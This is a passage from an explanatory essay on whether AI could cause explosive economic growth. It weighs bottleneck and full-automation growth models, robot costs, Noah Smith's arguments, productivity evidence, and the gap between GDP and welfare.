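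5. AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

The first condition depends on institutions as well as technology. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in early 2025 that AI would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, partly because government, health care and education adopt new methods slowly. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama similarly argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds most economies back. Governments often know what to build but can't get people to agree to it or carry it out. These are good reasons to expect uneven adoption, though a private company with AI-run rivals can't wait as long as a ministry can.

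The second condition is less obvious, because people may buy more of something when it gets cheaper but still spend less on it overall. Suppose machines' output accounts for a third of spending, and machines get 30 percent more productive every year. At first this adds about 10 percentage points to growth. But if s is 0.5 and their output becomes 100 times cheaper relative to everything else, its share of spending falls from 33 to about 5 percent. The same 30 percent improvement then adds only 1.4 points. Spending shifts towards whatever machines can't yet supply, including what Moll and Imas call messy jobs, relational goods and scarce physical inputs.

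The extreme scenario shows why the third condition could fail. If nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, output can keep rising only if they spend it or invest it. The model assumes there will always be buyers, so it can't show a slump caused by unemployed workers cutting their spending.

Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links can bring the risks of AI sooner even as they delay the benefits. An AI that was superhuman only at software could add little to output, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system.

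The fifth condition is probably unnecessary for a short burst of growth. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year to 2030, and faster research contributes almost nothing. Most of that growth comes from AI rapidly taking over existing work, which can't continue once little is left to take over. Keeping growth in double digits for decades would need another source, such as faster research or machines that build more machines.

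Moll and Imas have bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They also make a stronger claim, that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. If growth peaked at 12 percent in 2032, they would win the bet but their claim would be wrong.

### If machines could do everything

The ceilings in these models exist because people or equipment remain scarce. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that growth models often predict an explosion by default once AI can replace people at most or all tasks. Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually has too few workers to run them. If machines ran themselves and built more machines, the economy could keep growing by reinvesting its output. Growth would then be

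i × q − d

where i is the share of output that people reinvest, q is how much a dollar of machines produces in a year, and d is the share of machines that wears out. Jones and Tonetti set i at 20 percent and d at 5 percent, with capital worth 2.5 times annual output, so q is 0.4. These figures give growth of only 3 percent, even with full automation. Growth of 30 percent would need each dollar of machines to produce $1.75 a year, or 70 cents if people reinvested half of everything they made. Full automation removes the limit set by the number of workers, but growth still depends on how cheap and productive the machines are.

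Robots are therefore a central uncertainty. Kording and Marinescu report that the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation. The price fell by about 5 percent a year, and the decline has been slowing. The price of a given AI task, by contrast, has been halving roughly every six months. If AI could design cheaper robots and control them well, robot prices might fall much faster. Even then, as Conversable Economist notes, AI would not create more land or natural resources.

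Some models predict very fast growth long before machines can do everything. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent when AI affects 30 percent of workers' tasks. The two models therefore differ less than their reputations suggest. The larger disagreement is about how soon AI will reach that level.

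*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, presents a model in which long-run growth doubles if 8 percent of tasks are automated and explodes if only 13 percent are. The model assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so no task is a true bottleneck. Measuring that elasticity for AI would do more to settle the argument than another demonstration of AI's abilities.

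The optimists have some historical support. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the industrial revolution, and that poor countries catching up with rich ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. Those countries could copy existing technology from elsewhere, which the richest countries can't do. But their experience shows that people can build factories, roads and power stations fast enough for double-digit growth, so the speed of construction alone need not rule it out.

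Other critics object to any use of the past as a guide. Coey writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that there is "nothing particularly 'AI'" about Jones and Tonetti's model, whose parts any growth economist would have recognised ten years ago. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest case in Charles Jones's paper, because it expects machines to take over tasks sooner than Jones assumes. The objection is reasonable, since neither of the two cases in Jones's paper allows for a machine that can learn almost any job. But critics who reject the historical rates need other evidence of how fast automation will proceed.

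### Gains without greater intelligence

Noah Smith, writing in Noahpinion, takes seriously the idea that humans may already be near the limit of what intelligence can do, but he gives three reasons why AI could still make the world much richer.

People can run as many copies of an AI as they can build computers for. Smith extends this argument to physical work done by robots, which better batteries have made more practical. A data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant. Each person would then direct many machines, as in earlier industrial revolutions, even if no machine was cleverer than its owner.

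His second reason is practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. No single employee could explain how to make them, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across the workforce. Smith imagines workers wearing smart glasses and gloves while sensors record the rest of the factory. AI could then suggest small improvements, learn which ones worked and try again. Lagging companies could catch up much faster, and the leaders could improve faster too.

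Recording this knowledge could be worth a great deal because it would help good methods spread. But the gain from catching up ends when the laggards reach the leaders, and each experiment on a production line still takes as long as the process itself. A company that spent decades acquiring such knowledge might also refuse to let anyone record it.

Smith's third reason is that the world may contain regularities that are too complex for a person to understand but that a machine can use. He calls them cloud laws. Linguists failed for decades to reduce conversation to simple rules, yet AI models now converse fluently. Smith suggests that plasma, turbulence and even economies might work the same way. AI weather forecasts are encouraging, but nobody knows how many other fields contain such patterns, and some may be chaotic.

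All three reasons depend on computers' ability to work in large numbers, process vast amounts of data and notice tiny details. They are good grounds for thinking that AI would be important even if intelligence had a limit. They give less support to the scalar view, because Smith expects these gains even if machines never become much more intelligent than people.

### What the productivity record can show

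EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity* concludes that economy-wide data cannot yet show whether AI is having an effect, let alone how large it is. The decent but unremarkable productivity growth that Smith describes therefore does not necessarily favour the lower forecasts. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* says that earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in the figures because businesses first had to change how they worked.

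Early studies of particular tasks and occupations found that AI raised productivity by 15 to 56 percent, according to Kording and Marinescu, but studies covering all industries found much less. In Danish research, people who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, and in an American survey from late 2024, the saving across all workers was 1.4 percent. These figures predate AI that can work for hours without help, so they are poor evidence of how AI affects productivity now.

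National figures are also too noisy to reveal a small change. If unrelated events such as recessions and strikes typically move annual growth 1.5 percentage points from its average, the modest scenario's 0.4-point increase would take about 54 years to detect with the usual statistical confidence. The substantial scenario's 3.4-point increase would be detectable within about a year.

But those larger increases have not had time to appear. The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and differ almost entirely after 2027, so all three predict an ordinary year in 2026. If growth is still about 2 percent in 2030, that will be strong evidence against the extreme scenario, though it won't show whether the cause was slow adoption, scarce capital or limited AI.

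An early rise in growth could also be misleading. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not the AI they run later proves useful. A better test would be productivity over several years in the industries that use AI rather than those that supply it.

### What the extra output would be for

GDP measures output, not welfare, as the economist Diane Coyle stresses in her 2014 history of it. Much of what AI produces may hardly appear in GDP. A free answer from a chatbot adds little to GDP, even if it saves someone a week of worry. A cheap pill that replaced an expensive operation could reduce health care spending while making patients better off.

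Charles Jones considers health one of the most important possible gains from AI. According to Conversable Economist, people who doubt that faster growth is worth the disruption might feel differently about several more decades of healthy life. Such a gain would depend on drug trials and treatments that take years to test, and it could be enormous even if GDP kept growing at 2 percent.

The value of extra output also depends on what people still lack. A family whose income rose tenfold would not want ten times as many meals or films. It might want a house in a better location, but if every family were ten times as rich, they would mostly bid up the price of the same land.
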